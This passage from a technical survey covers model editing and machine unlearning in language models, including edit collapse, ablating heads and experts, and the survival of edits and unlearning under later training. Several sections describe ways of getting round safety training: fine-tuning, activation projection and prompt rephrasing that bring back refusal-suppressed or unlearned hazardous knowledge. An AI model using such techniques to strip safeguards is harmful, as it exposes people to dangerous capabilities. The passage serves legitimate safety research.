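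Their explanation is that each successive MEMIT update balances the new fact against the model's original knowledge but ignores the earlier edits. In the worst case, the total change to the weights then grows in proportion to the number of edits. If the method also takes the earlier keys into account, the worst-case change grows only logarithmically, and for a batch it doesn't grow with the number of edits. Liu and colleagues derived a successive update that produces the same weights as a batch at every step, apart from rounding errors. A developer who has kept the original weights and a list of all edits could also apply them all to the original weights as one batch.

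Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what the accumulated changes destroy in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*. They split the MLP matrices of Llama-3-8B into separate input-output directions and ranked these by strength. The strongest directions, which made up only 5% of the total strength, alone recovered about 63% of the model's performance on general language tests. Randomly changing the strong directions also did the most harm. They then made 2,000 edits with MEMIT in 20 rounds. The model remained stable for ten rounds but had collapsed almost completely by the twentieth, when its strongest directions were nearly at right angles to the original ones.

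The proposed remedy, REVIVE, deletes the part of each update that touches the strongest directions. With it, MEMIT had an 83% success rate on Llama-3-8B in a test of 10,000 successive edits. These findings mean that a developer can't judge a long series of edits by checking the first few hundred, but they don't rule out a single, well-tested projection.

### Where to make the edit

Researchers call ROME and its successors "locate-then-edit" methods, which implies that a developer should find where a fact is stored and change it there. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to look for that location. They ran the model on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", ran it again with random noise added to the subject's embeddings, and then restored one activation at a time and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" returned. In GPT-2 XL, the middle MLP layers mattered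 most at the last token of the subject.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing predicts the best layer to edit for a particular fact. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at several layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and the tracing results explained only another 0.1%. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing placed there (a correlation of −0.13). ROME worked well at nearly every layer, including layers where the fact did not appear to be stored.

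They also tried erasing facts by lowering the probability of the true answer, which is closer to what a developer wants when removing knowledge. Tracing helped little there too. Across five kinds of edit and four editing methods, it explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation.

One possible explanation is that the layers share a residual stream, so a change in one layer can override what another wrote. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could hold any fact. If an edit works by overriding information from elsewhere, the original information may remain in the model, so a successful edit doesn't show that the information was removed.

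Localization still has uses. Hase and colleagues credit tracing with showing that MLP layers and the subject's last token matter, and ROME relies on both findings. They tested only short English statements of fact, in models with up to 6 billion parameters. Their main point is that tracing shows where a model carries information, which may not be the best place to intervene. A developer can address this by searching for that place with the same intervention they plan to use.

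### Switching off heads, neurons and experts

One way to edit the weights is ablation, which permanently switches off part of the model. Each MLP neuron adds to the residual stream through one column of the layer's second matrix, so a developer can switch the neuron off by setting that column to zero. For example, if the matrix is W = [[2, 0], [1, 1]], deleting the first neuron gives [[0, 0], [0, 1]]. The heads in an attention layer work independently, so a developer can switch one off by zeroing its block of columns in the layer's output matrix.

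Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, searched for the attention heads that particular skills depend on. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, and picking the five most important ones by trial and error would take 5,120 test runs. Instead, they switched off random groups of heads and recorded the score each time. They estimated each head's contribution with a regression that assumes most heads contribute nothing. This took as few as 100 runs. The table shows the average loss, in percentage points, after they switched off the top five heads for each skill.

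| Skill | Llama-3.1-8B: skill | Llama-3.1-8B: general tests | Qwen-2.5-7B: skill | Qwen-2.5-7B: general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40.6 | 1.0 | 60.5 | 1.0 |
| Writing code | 11.7 | 0.7 | 34.9 | 3.7 |
| Swearing | 80.0 | 0.5 | 61.2 | 0.3 |
| Rhyming | 18.3 | 2.7 | 27.7 | 3.6 |

Switching off just two heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its mathematics score by 35 points. Earlier work had found that one of these heads attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. The score on another arithmetic test also fell, so the heads weren't specific to one set of questions. But some heads in the early layers support almost everything the model does. Switching off one of those lowered the general scores by 38 points and made the model repeat itself.

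Hazardous knowledge was much harder to isolate. In Llama-3.1-8B, no choice of heads produced a large drop on WMDP. In the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama models, switching off one head reduced accuracy to chance on WMDP, but also on MMLU. A developer who looked only at WMDP would have concluded that the hazardous knowledge was gone. Bair and colleagues suspect that this head helps the model answer multiple-choice knowledge questions on any subject.

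The researchers describe the heads they found as necessary but not sufficient, because a model with only those heads performed poorly. Much of the skill must therefore lie elsewhere in the network, where ablating those heads leaves it intact. They wanted to locate capabilities, not remove them reliably. The drop in scores doesn't show how much training would restore those capabilities.

Single facts can also depend on small parts of a network. Many large models are now mixtures of experts, in which each MLP layer consists of many small networks (the experts) and a router picks a few for every token. In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) asked two such models the same factual questions in up to 42 languages. They looked for experts that the router favored in languages where the model answered correctly, then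 prevented the router from choosing them.

Blocking about 20 of roughly 6,000 experts eliminated 48.0% of the previously correct answers in GLM-4.5-Air and 35.5% in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen experts eliminated 5.0% and 4.4%, respectively. Unlike Hase and colleagues, Bandarkar and colleagues found that localization predicted where an intervention would work, though they blocked experts instead of rewriting facts.

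The result still falls well short of removal. In GLM-4.5-Air, only 69 of 381 questions became unanswerable in every language. The method was also much less effective for facts the model had known in more than 80% of the languages. In a few cases, blocking experts corrected a wrong answer, which the researchers take as a sign of alternative routes to the same knowledge. The best-known facts may have the most such routes, and a dangerous fact that appears in many documents could be one of those facts.

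### Survival of edited facts in later training

Fine-tuning a model after editing it can weaken the edit. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited facts in several models and then fine-tuned the models on unrelated questions. The size of the effect depended heavily on the model and the method. After 10,000 MEMIT edits, GPT-J gave the new answer 96.6% of the time. This fell to 66.5% after fine-tuning with LoRA, but only to 89.4% after fine-tuning all weights. In Llama 2 with 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, the success rate fell from 93.2% to 50.5% with LoRA and to 24.4% with full fine-tuning.

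A model that loses an edit doesn't necessarily return to the old fact. In one case, an edit changed a person's place of work from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered "London". That edit would still have worked for a developer who only wanted the model to stop saying "Paris".

Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found that fine-tuning made GPT-2 XL lose edited facts more readily than facts learned in pretraining. The difference disappeared when they fine-tuned only the layers after the fortieth of 48, leaving the edited layer unchanged. Cheng and colleagues found that freezing the edited layers in Llama 2 preserved fewer edits. Of 100 edits, 98% worked after they fine-tuned all layers, but only 72% did after they fine-tuned all except the edited ones. They suspect that training fewer layers forces larger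 changes in each. Wen and Zhang trained only a few layers close to the output, which may explain why their edits survived.

### Survival of a stored projection

Glass and colleagues asked the same question about edits to general behavior. They made two edits to five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, each on a fresh copy of the model. One edit strengthened a direction for brief answers, and the other weakened or removed a direction for refusing harmful requests, a behavior that is easy to measure. They then fine-tuned all the weights on 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a general collection of questions and answers.

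The table shows the average length, in tokens, of answers to 300 requests for a brief summary, and the share of 100 harmful requests that each model refused.

| Model | Length, original | Length, edited | Length, fine-tuned | Refusal, original | Refusal, edited | Refusal, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
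| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.62 |
| Mean | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.61 |

The effect on brevity varied by model, which the average doesn't show. The three Llama models kept their short answers or made them even shorter, while SOLAR returned to its original length and Qwen went most of the way back. Refusal returned at least partly in every model, and the edit lost 69% of its effect on average. Glass and colleagues attribute the difference between the two behaviors to the training data. They estimate that about 0.1% of the OpenOrca examples, or roughly 260, are refusals, while few examples directly reward long-windedness. The same training barely changed refusal in unedited models, raising the average from 0.90 to 0.94.

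Training left the edit almost entirely in place, so a reversal of the edit does not explain why the behavior returned. In the running example, the original layer writes along d according to the row dᵀW = (2, 0.8), and the stored projection changes that row to (0, 0). Reversal would move the row back toward (2, 0.8). Across all the researchers' runs, an average of 0.4% of the row's original length returned, and never more than 2%. This percentage was not significantly related to how much of the behavior returned.

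Training changed the weights along the direction d about three times as much as along a random direction, but it didn't restore the old pattern. In the example, it might have moved the row from (0, 0) to (−0.004, 0.01), which is at right angles to (2, 0.8). The layer then writes along d again, but very weakly and in response to different inputs. Cheng and colleagues saw something similar with edited facts, where fine-tuning shifted the activations almost at right angles to the shift the edit had caused.

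So the models must have recovered the behavior in some other way. Deleting one direction leaves most of what a model needs to refuse, such as its ability to recognize a harmful request and its knowledge of how refusals are worded. Training may only have to reconnect these parts. About 260 refusals among 262,144 examples were apparently enough to restore the behavior, which suggests that the edit had suppressed refusal rather than removed it. Confirming this would require comparing the edited models with models that had never learned to refuse.

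Glass and colleagues didn't identify how the model now produces the behavior. They measured the change only in the matrices that write the output of the attention and MLP layers, so the changes that restored the behavior could be in other weights, such as those that determine which tokens a head attends to. They also suspect that the recovered behavior no longer depends on d, in which case applying the same projection again would do nothing, but they haven't tested this. Finding the edit intact in the weights is only weak evidence that it still works, so developers have to test the model's behavior again after every round of training.

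In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the edited models by reinforcement learning, using a second model to score their answers. Both edits survived almost completely, with answers averaging 59.4 tokens and a refusal rate of 0.07. Unedited models averaged 95.9 tokens after the same training, so the edit caused the short answers.

The two experiments differed in several ways that could each explain the result, so they don't show that reinforcement learning disturbs edits less than supervised fine-tuning does. They used different data, and only the supervised experiment gave the models written refusals to imitate. Reinforcement learning just gave low scores to harmful answers, a much sparser signal. It also ran for about 420 steps instead of 1,024, with a learning rate one-tenth as large. Glass and colleagues also warn against comparing the two methods.

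A fairer test would vary the number of refusals in the data while keeping everything else the same. Until someone runs that test, it is safest to assume that a stored edit will last only if later training doesn't teach the model the behavior again. A company that publishes its weights can't control that later training. For models that a company runs itself, Glass and colleagues recommend steering at run time instead, because the company can compute a new vector after each round of fine-tuning.

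## Unlearning by further training of a finished model

For unlearning, the developer needs only a collection of documents on the unwanted subject, whereas model editing requires a list of every fact. Li and colleagues, for example, trained on biology papers and GitHub code, without using the WMDP questions themselves.

### The common form

Nearly all methods minimize a sum of two terms:

L = L_f + λL_r

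The forget term L_f trains the model to change its behavior on the forget set, the retain term L_r trains it to preserve its behavior on the retain set, and λ sets the balance between the two. The retain term is often the ordinary training loss, but it can also be the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from the original ones, or the squared distance between the new and old activations.

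The methods differ mainly in the forget term. In the table, p is the probability the model gives to a forget text, h is the model's activation at a chosen layer, and p_ref and h_ref are the same quantities for the original model.

| Method | Forget term | Where the term is lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | log p | Nowhere, since log p can fall forever |
| Negative preference optimization (NPO) | (2/β) log(1 + (p/p_ref)^β) | p near 0 |
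| Maximum entropy | −H, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ over all tokens i | All tokens equally likely |
| RMU | ‖h − cu‖², where u is a fixed random direction and c a length | h equal to cu |
| Representation rerouting | max(0, cos(h, h_ref)) | h at right angles to h_ref, or further away |

### Lowering the probability of the text

Gradient difference minimizes the loss −L_forget + λL_retain. Without the retain term, the method is called gradient ascent. The forget loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the text to be forgotten, and it has no upper limit. It is 6.9 when p is one in a thousand and 13.8 when p is one in a million, so lowering p from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces −L_forget as much as lowering it from 1 to one in a thousand.

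The gradient doesn't fade as the model forgets, either. In a simple classifier with input x, where p is the probability the model gives the true answer, the gradient for that answer's score is (1 − p)x, which approaches its full size x as p approaches zero. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the resulting deterioration catastrophic collapse. They used TOFU, a test in which a model first learns about 200 invented authors and then has to forget some of them. When Llama-2-7B-chat had to forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent did best at the sixth training step and then deteriorated sharply, even with a retain loss. A developer could stop training early, but the best step varied from case to case without a clear pattern.

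NPO limits the runaway. Zhang and colleagues derived it from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor one answer over another, by dropping the favored answer. The resulting gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

w = 2p^β / (p^β + p_ref^β)

At the start, p equals p_ref and w is 1. With β = 1, w falls to 0.18 when p is a tenth of its original value and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth. Texts the model has already unlearned therefore have little effect on further training. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. In a simple logistic model, Zhang and colleagues proved that the model's parameters move away from their starting values in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

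NPO slows the collapse but doesn't always prevent it. On TOFU, Zhang and colleagues used a statistical test to compare the treated model's answers with those of a model retrained without the forgotten authors. A method passed if the test couldn't tell them apart. When 10% of the authors were to be forgotten, only NPO with a retain loss passed while keeping most of the model's usefulness. With more weight on the retain loss, it also passed at 50% and 90%. But in *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) left NPO out of their TOFU results for Llama-3.2-3B because the model failed to converge and tended to collapse. TOFU is also a fairly easy test. Ren and colleagues point out that its facts come from a recent round of fine-tuning, which makes them easier to control than facts from pretraining.

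### Maximizing uncertainty

Lowering the probability of the true answer doesn't determine what the model will answer instead. Suppose the model gives four possible tokens the probabilities (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the first being correct. The entropy is 0.94. Gradient ascent might lead to (0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01), which has an entropy of 0.17, so the model would be more confident in a wrong answer than it was in the right one. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) criticizes gradient ascent for such unpredictable results and proposes maximizing the entropy of every next-token prediction. In this example, the target would be (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), which has the maximum entropy of 1.39.

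Real vocabularies are far larger, and *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) argues that spreading probability over all of their tokens is unnecessary and takes too much computation. Its method raises the entropy only among the K highest-scoring tokens, but a user could still find the true answer by sampling repeatedly. If the answer remained among ten equally likely candidates, a user who sampled ten times would have a 65% chance of seeing it.

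*Leak@k* (2025) describes a variant of NPO that lowers the entropy instead, so that the model concentrates on a few harmless outputs and rarely produces an undesired one. This gives more control over what users see but imitates ignorance less closely than high entropy does.

### Moving the activations

RMU and representation rerouting compute their losses on activations inside the model instead of its output probabilities. RMU's retain term is the squared distance between the new and old activations. On forget text, RMU trains activations toward a random target, which leaves later layers with something close to noise. Li and colleagues found that it was enough to compute the loss at one layer and train only that layer and the two before it, which kept the method practical for a model with 34 billion parameters.

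The first version of their paper used a more specific target. They took a model's activations for "You are a novice at [hazardous topic]", subtracted those for "You are an expert at [hazardous topic]", and trained the model to add the difference to its activations on forget text. Zephyr-7B's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on WMDP biology and from 58.5% to 57.0% on MMLU. Later work showed that a random direction also works if it stays fixed throughout training. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reduced Zephyr-7B's WMDP accuracy from 54.4% to 26.5% by adding one fixed random vector, but only to 53.1% by drawing a new vector at every step. The new vectors average out to zero, so the model minimizes its training loss by leaving its activations unchanged.

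*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced representation rerouting to interrupt a model in the middle of a harmful answer. The forget term penalizes the cosine between the new activation and the old one, so there is no target vector, and any new activation at right angles to the old one satisfies the term. If the old activation is (2, 1), both (−1, 2) and (−100, 200) satisfy it completely, because the cosine ignores length. This is consistent with the paper's observation that activations often become much longer once the method takes effect.

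### When both sets need the same weights

The forget and retain terms conflict when the two sets depend on the same features. Take a model with two weights, the first of which serves a shared feature, such as reading scientific terms, while the second matters only for the forget set. Let the gradients of the two losses be

g_f = (3, 4) on the forget set

g_r = (2, 0) on the retain set

To raise the forget loss, training moves the weights along g_f. With a learning rate of 0.01, the step is (0.03, 0.04). For small steps, the change in a loss is the dot product of its gradient with the step. So the forget loss rises by 3 × 0.03 + 4 × 0.04 = 0.25, and the retain loss rises by 2 × 0.03 = 0.06, entirely because of the change in the first weight.

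Projection removes the part of g_f that lies along g_r:

g_f − (g_f·g_r / g_r·g_r) g_r = (3, 4) − (6/4)(2, 0) = (0, 4)

The step is now (0, 0.04). It leaves the retain loss unchanged and raises the forget loss by 0.16, about a third less than before.

Gradient difference moves the weights along g_f − λg_r. With λ = 1, the forget loss rises by 0.19 and the retain loss rises by 0.02. Setting λ = 1.5 gives the same step as projection. But the overlap changes during training, so a fixed λ will usually be too small or too large, whereas projection adjusts to the overlap at every step. Ren and colleagues describe another remedy, NGDiff, which divides each gradient by its length before subtracting. In the example, NGDiff moves the weights along (0.6, 0.8) − (1, 0) = (−0.4, 0.8), which raises the forget loss by 0.02 and lowers the retain loss by 0.008.

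*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) builds a related projection into an unlearning method. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Yi-34B-Chat, the method reduced WMDP accuracy more than RMU did and kept MMLU accuracy slightly higher. But projection protects only what the retain set contains, because a skill missing from that set adds nothing to g_r. It also leaves the shared feature intact, along with whatever that feature contributes to the unwanted subject.

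### Damage to neighboring knowledge

Unlearning a subject does the most damage to closely related subjects. After Li and colleagues applied their method to Zephyr-7B, its average MMLU score fell only slightly, but its scores in virology and computer security fell sharply, while those in college biology and college computer science were largely preserved. They used general Wikipedia text as the retain set. They had also collected harmless biology and security texts, which might have protected the related subjects, but the method worked better without them because training on them restored some of the unwanted knowledge. A developer therefore has to choose between preserving related subjects and removing the target knowledge thoroughly.

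Some of the damage comes from applying the forget loss equally to every word. Gradient ascent on "The author of *Watermelon on the Moon* was born in 1988" also lowers the probability of "The author of" and "was born in". Ren and colleagues report that models keep more of their abilities when the retain set contains sentences of the same form, because training on these restores the probability of the common phrases. Other methods apply the forget loss only to the words that carry the fact.

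Unlearning can be too narrow or too broad. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each. A model treated with NPO no longer answered a biology question in English but gave the same information in Spanish. A model treated with gradient difference also lost knowledge outside the target subject. These are single cases, so they don't show how often either failure occurs.

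### Garbled answers where a refusal was wanted

None of the five forget terms teaches a model to decline politely. Liao and colleagues' NPO model returned a long string of meaningless repeated characters when asked what distinguishes one bacterial secretion system from similar ones. Users are likely to mistake such an answer for a malfunction. *Distinguishable Deletion* attributes the problem to how gradient difference lowers the target token's score without constraining the scores of other tokens, so the lost probability can shift to any of them.

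Training on refusals alone would produce fluent answers but leave the knowledge in place. Two methods from 2026 therefore combine erasure with refusal. In one, Liao and colleagues had a reasoning model explain why each forget example falls within the forbidden subject and write a suitable refusal. They then trained on these explanations and refusals with the ordinary loss and added a gradient-ascent loss on the original text. The explanations are meant to help the trained model recognize related questions that aren't in the forget set. On WMDP, the method did better than the alternatives in both forgetting and retention.

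*Distinguishable Deletion* uses a quantity called free energy, computed from the scores z that the model gives to all tokens:

E = −log Σ exp(z)

If three tokens have scores of (5, 0, 0), E is −5.0, and if all three are zero, E is −1.1. Low energy thus tends to indicate that the model has an answer. Training separates the energy of forget inputs from that of retain inputs, and at run time the software returns a refusal when the energy crosses a threshold. The paper reports average gains over earlier methods of 24.6% for Llama models and 33.3% for Qwen models across three benchmarks.

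Energy is an imperfect measure of knowledge. Scores of (5, 5, 5) give the same probabilities as (0, 0, 0) but a different energy, −6.1, so the threshold has to be chosen for each model. Like run-time steering, the refusal mechanism gives no protection against someone who has the weights, so only the erasure remains as a defense in that case.

### Side behaviors from the target vector

Dang and colleagues replaced RMU's random target vector with one that represents a concept, such as truthfulness. They trained classifiers to recognize such concepts from a model's activations and used the classifier's direction as the target vector, v. The forget term then pulled activations on hazardous text toward h_ref + cv. The retain set was Wikipedia text, as in Li and colleagues' work. All figures in the table are percentages.

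| Model and concept | Behavior measured | Before | Random vector | Concept vector | WMDP before | WMDP with concept vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, truthfulness | Correct answers on a truthfulness test | 39.0 | 38.4 | 44.9 | 54.4 | 28.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, refusal | Harmless requests refused | 3.8 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 58.7 | 31.8 |
| Mistral-7B, naming capitals | Capital given in reply to a bare country name | 11.9 | 7.7 | 70.4 | 55.7 | 26.6 |

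The models unlearned much of the hazardous material and also acquired the new behavior, even on inputs unrelated to biology or security. The harmless requests were in neither the forget set nor the retain set, so no part of the loss directly controlled the models' responses to them. Steering with the same vectors at run time also changed the behavior but didn't produce selective forgetting, since WMDP and MMLU scores either stayed the same or fell together.

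Unlearning can produce dangerous side behaviors. When Dang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to remove the refusal direction from its activations on forget text, its WMDP accuracy fell to 38.4%, but it also went from refusing 98.1% of harmful requests to refusing 1.9%.

A random vector is unlikely to match a concept by accident. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the chance that its cosine with a given concept vector exceeds 0.1 in absolute value is less than one in 100 million. Unlearning with a random vector can still damage unrelated behavior. In one experiment, Mistral-7B correctly labeled 89.8% of positive film reviews before such unlearning and 6.1% afterward, because it mostly gave neither of the two permitted labels. Developers therefore need to test unrelated behavior even when the target vector has no meaning.

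### Detoxification by erasing a distinction

Unlearning can also target a tendency, such as continuing prompts with toxic text. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) introduces REPO, which uses two continuations of each prompt, one toxic and one not, and trains the model until its activations no longer reveal which of the two it is processing.

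A small second network, the discriminator, looks at the activation of each token in the last transformer block and guesses whether the text is toxic. The discriminator learns to guess well, while the language model learns to make it fail. A gradient reversal layer between the two lets them train together by passing activations forward unchanged and flipping the sign of the gradient on the way back. The language model minimizes

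αL_retain − (1 − α)L_disc

where L_disc is the discriminator's loss, L_retain is the KL divergence from the original model on the harmless continuations, and α sets the balance. If the final activations are the same for toxic and harmless text, the model will continue both in the same way.

In GPT-2 Small, REPO lowered the average toxicity of continuations on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of prompts not used in training, from 0.512 to 0.191. An automated tool produced these scores, which estimate the probability that a reader would find the text toxic. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 28.0 to 28.2. An older erasure method without the token-by-token comparison lowered toxicity only to 0.375 and raised perplexity to 34.0. When the researchers averaged activations over groups of tokens before passing them to the discriminator, the changes spread to harmless words and the results got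 worse.

They compared REPO with other methods on two larger models and then fine-tuned each treated model on ten examples from the forget set. The table shows toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts.

| Method | GPT-2 Medium, treated | GPT-2 Medium, fine-tuned | Gemma-2B, treated | Gemma-2B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.513 | – | 0.486 | – |
| REPO | 0.206 | 0.294 | 0.215 | 0.257 |
| DPO | 0.224 | 0.357 | 0.244 | 0.304 |
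| NPO | 0.230 | 0.377 | 0.439 | 0.461 |
| RMU | 0.363 | 0.463 | 0.356 | 0.579 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.332 | 0.678 | 0.412 | 0.402 |

REPO did best in every column, though its lead over DPO in Gemma-2B was modest. Gemma-2B's MMLU accuracy was 41.8% before REPO and 42.2% after. RMU and representation rerouting may have done poorly partly because their inventors designed them for hazardous content, not everyday rudeness.

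The results are weaker evidence of removal than they may seem, because ten examples make a very mild attack and the comparison lacks a model that never saw toxic text. Another attack, which required no training, computed the average difference between the original and treated models' activations and projected it out at run time. In GPT-2 Medium, this raised the REPO-treated model's toxicity from 0.206 to 0.308, restoring about a third of what the treatment had removed. In Gemma-2B, it had almost no effect. REPO may also be a poor choice for a model that has to recognize toxic text, for instance to moderate comments, because it is designed to erase the difference between toxic and harmless language.

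### Whether the knowledge is gone

Li and colleagues found some signs that the knowledge had been deleted. They trained linear classifiers on the activations of their unlearned models to pick the right answers to WMDP questions, and these did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for jailbreaks extracted an answer from the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps but got only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. We would also expect both results if the knowledge were still in the weights but the activations were too scrambled for the model to use it. Dang and colleagues concede that their variants may only mask knowledge.

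An experiment on TOFU, described by Ren and colleagues, suggests that gradient ascent also masks knowledge rather than deleting it. The experiment compared three groups of questions about invented authors. The model had learned and kept the first group, learned and then unlearned the second, and never been trained on the third. Activations for the unlearned questions formed a separate cluster, far from those for the other two groups. If unlearning had deleted the facts, these activations should have resembled those for the third group.

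This also explains why an unlearned model can fail on an ordinary question when a forbidden one appears next to it in the prompt. Ren and colleagues conclude that the forbidden text triggers a show of ignorance. Other wordings may not trigger it, and in some tests a model that answered a full question wrongly answered a fragment of it correctly. However, a successful attack does not always mean that the model retained the knowledge. Attacks that optimize the model's input vectors directly can extract statements that the model never learned, because the optimized vectors supply the information.

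Yang and colleagues looked for the masking in individual neurons. They estimated how much each one contributes to the probability P of an answer by multiplying its activation by a gradient:

A = h × ∂P/∂h

A is positive when the neuron supports the answer and negative when it works against it. Suppose one neuron contributes +3 to a fact. Unlearning could reduce this to 0, or it could leave the +3 in place and give a second neuron a contribution of −3. Both remove the answer, but in the second case it returns as soon as later training disturbs the second neuron. Yang and colleagues call neurons like this second one spurious unlearning neurons.

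Researchers applied the usual unlearning methods to facts about celebrities in Llama-3.2-3B and found that negative contributions generally grew more than positive ones shrank. With gradient difference, the new negative contributions arose mainly in the parts of the attention layers that determine which tokens a head attends to. This suggests the model kept the facts but stopped connecting them to the question.

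Yang and colleagues also converted activations from the middle of the network into token scores and checked how often the right answer scored higher than a random wrong one. If the model had no knowledge of the answer, this should happen half the time. After gradient difference, the right answer scored higher only about 20% of the time in some layers. A result so far below chance reveals the answer, because someone could pick the option that the model avoids.

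Their remedy, SSIUU, adds a penalty to gradient difference for changing negative contributions, so training has to reduce the positive ones instead. The right answer then scored higher about half the time, as it should. Because the penalty acts on the same quantity that Yang and colleagues used to diagnose the problem, better contribution scores alone would be weak evidence that the remedy works. They therefore also retrained the models on a tenth of the forgotten facts and tested them on the rest, all of which the models had answered wrongly after unlearning. The model treated with gradient difference now answered 48.1% correctly, and the one treated with SSIUU answered 14.8% correctly.

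On TOFU, the corresponding scores were 45.4% and 31.8%, up from about 18 to 19% before retraining. After retraining on ordinary instructions instead, both methods scored about 21%. Preventing spurious neurons therefore seems to make unlearning more durable, but much of the knowledge still came back.

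## Why fine-tuning brings unlearned capabilities back

A small amount of further training restores most of what unlearning seems to remove. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and each has led to a method meant to make unlearning last.

### How quickly the knowledge returns

Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and attacked the resulting models in eleven ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt. Of the other six, two disturbed the model's activations, one deleted some of its weights, and three fine-tuned it on either Wikipedia text or biology papers. Each attack had to work for all questions at once, which ruled out tricks that force the right answer to a single question.

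The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biology questions before and after the most successful attack of each kind. It also gives the unlearning score and the MT-Bench grade for longer answers.

| Method | Unlearning score | WMDP, treated | WMDP, best prompt attack | WMDP, best tampering | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
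| ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| PB&J (PullBack & proJect) | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| RMU | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| RepNoise (Representation Noising) | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Gradient difference | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance) | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

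Prompt attacks recovered at most 14 percentage points of accuracy. Tampering recovered between 31 and 47 points for every method except TAR, and ELM's model ended up scoring slightly higher than the original. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 training steps, and for six of the eight methods a single step raised accuracy by over 25 points. That little training could hardly teach a model biology from scratch, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

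TAR prepares the model for such attacks. During unlearning it repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, then adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack fails. If A(θ) stands for the weights θ after an attack, TAR roughly minimizes

L_f(A(θ)) + λL_r(θ)

TAR's forget term has to stay low for the attacked model, while its retain term applies to the model the developer will release. Only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised the TAR model's accuracy by more than 10 points, but the model could barely write. WMDP accuracy fell by 0.42 and combined utility by 0.38, which gives an unlearning score of (0.42 − 0.38) / 0.45, or 0.09. Che and colleagues don't count the model's robustness as a success, because a model this badly damaged would resist attacks almost regardless of what caused the damage.

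Fine-tuning is also a useful test for models whose weights stay private. Che and colleagues tested 65 models: eight versions of each treated model, saved during training, and a TAR model that its developers had published. In 64 of them, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. The same was true of 60 models when the UK AI Security Institute tried its own prompt attacks, which most of Che's team hadn't seen. A developer who finds that fine-tuning recovers little can therefore expect prompts to recover little too, although this evidence comes from versions of a single original model.

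Testing an unlearning method only with prompts can make it look more effective than it is. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) rephrased the WMDP biology questions, translated them and put irrelevant text in front of them. With one kind of irrelevant text, a Zephyr-7B model treated with ELM answered 57.3% correctly, against 66.5% for the original model. RMU and TAR withstood every variation, and simple classifiers trained on the RMU model's activations found no trace of the answers. Jang and colleagues concluded that these two methods remove knowledge more robustly. Yet the RMU model in Che and colleagues' study went from 0.26 to 0.57 under fine-tuning, so RMU's scrambled activations can hide knowledge from both prompts and classifiers.

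Newer methods still have this weakness. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) reports that relearning attacks are much more aggressive than prompt attacks. The method in *BLADE* (2026) held up well against four kinds of attack that used only the model's inputs and outputs, but performed worse when the attacker could fine-tune the model on the forgotten data.

### Same outputs, different weights

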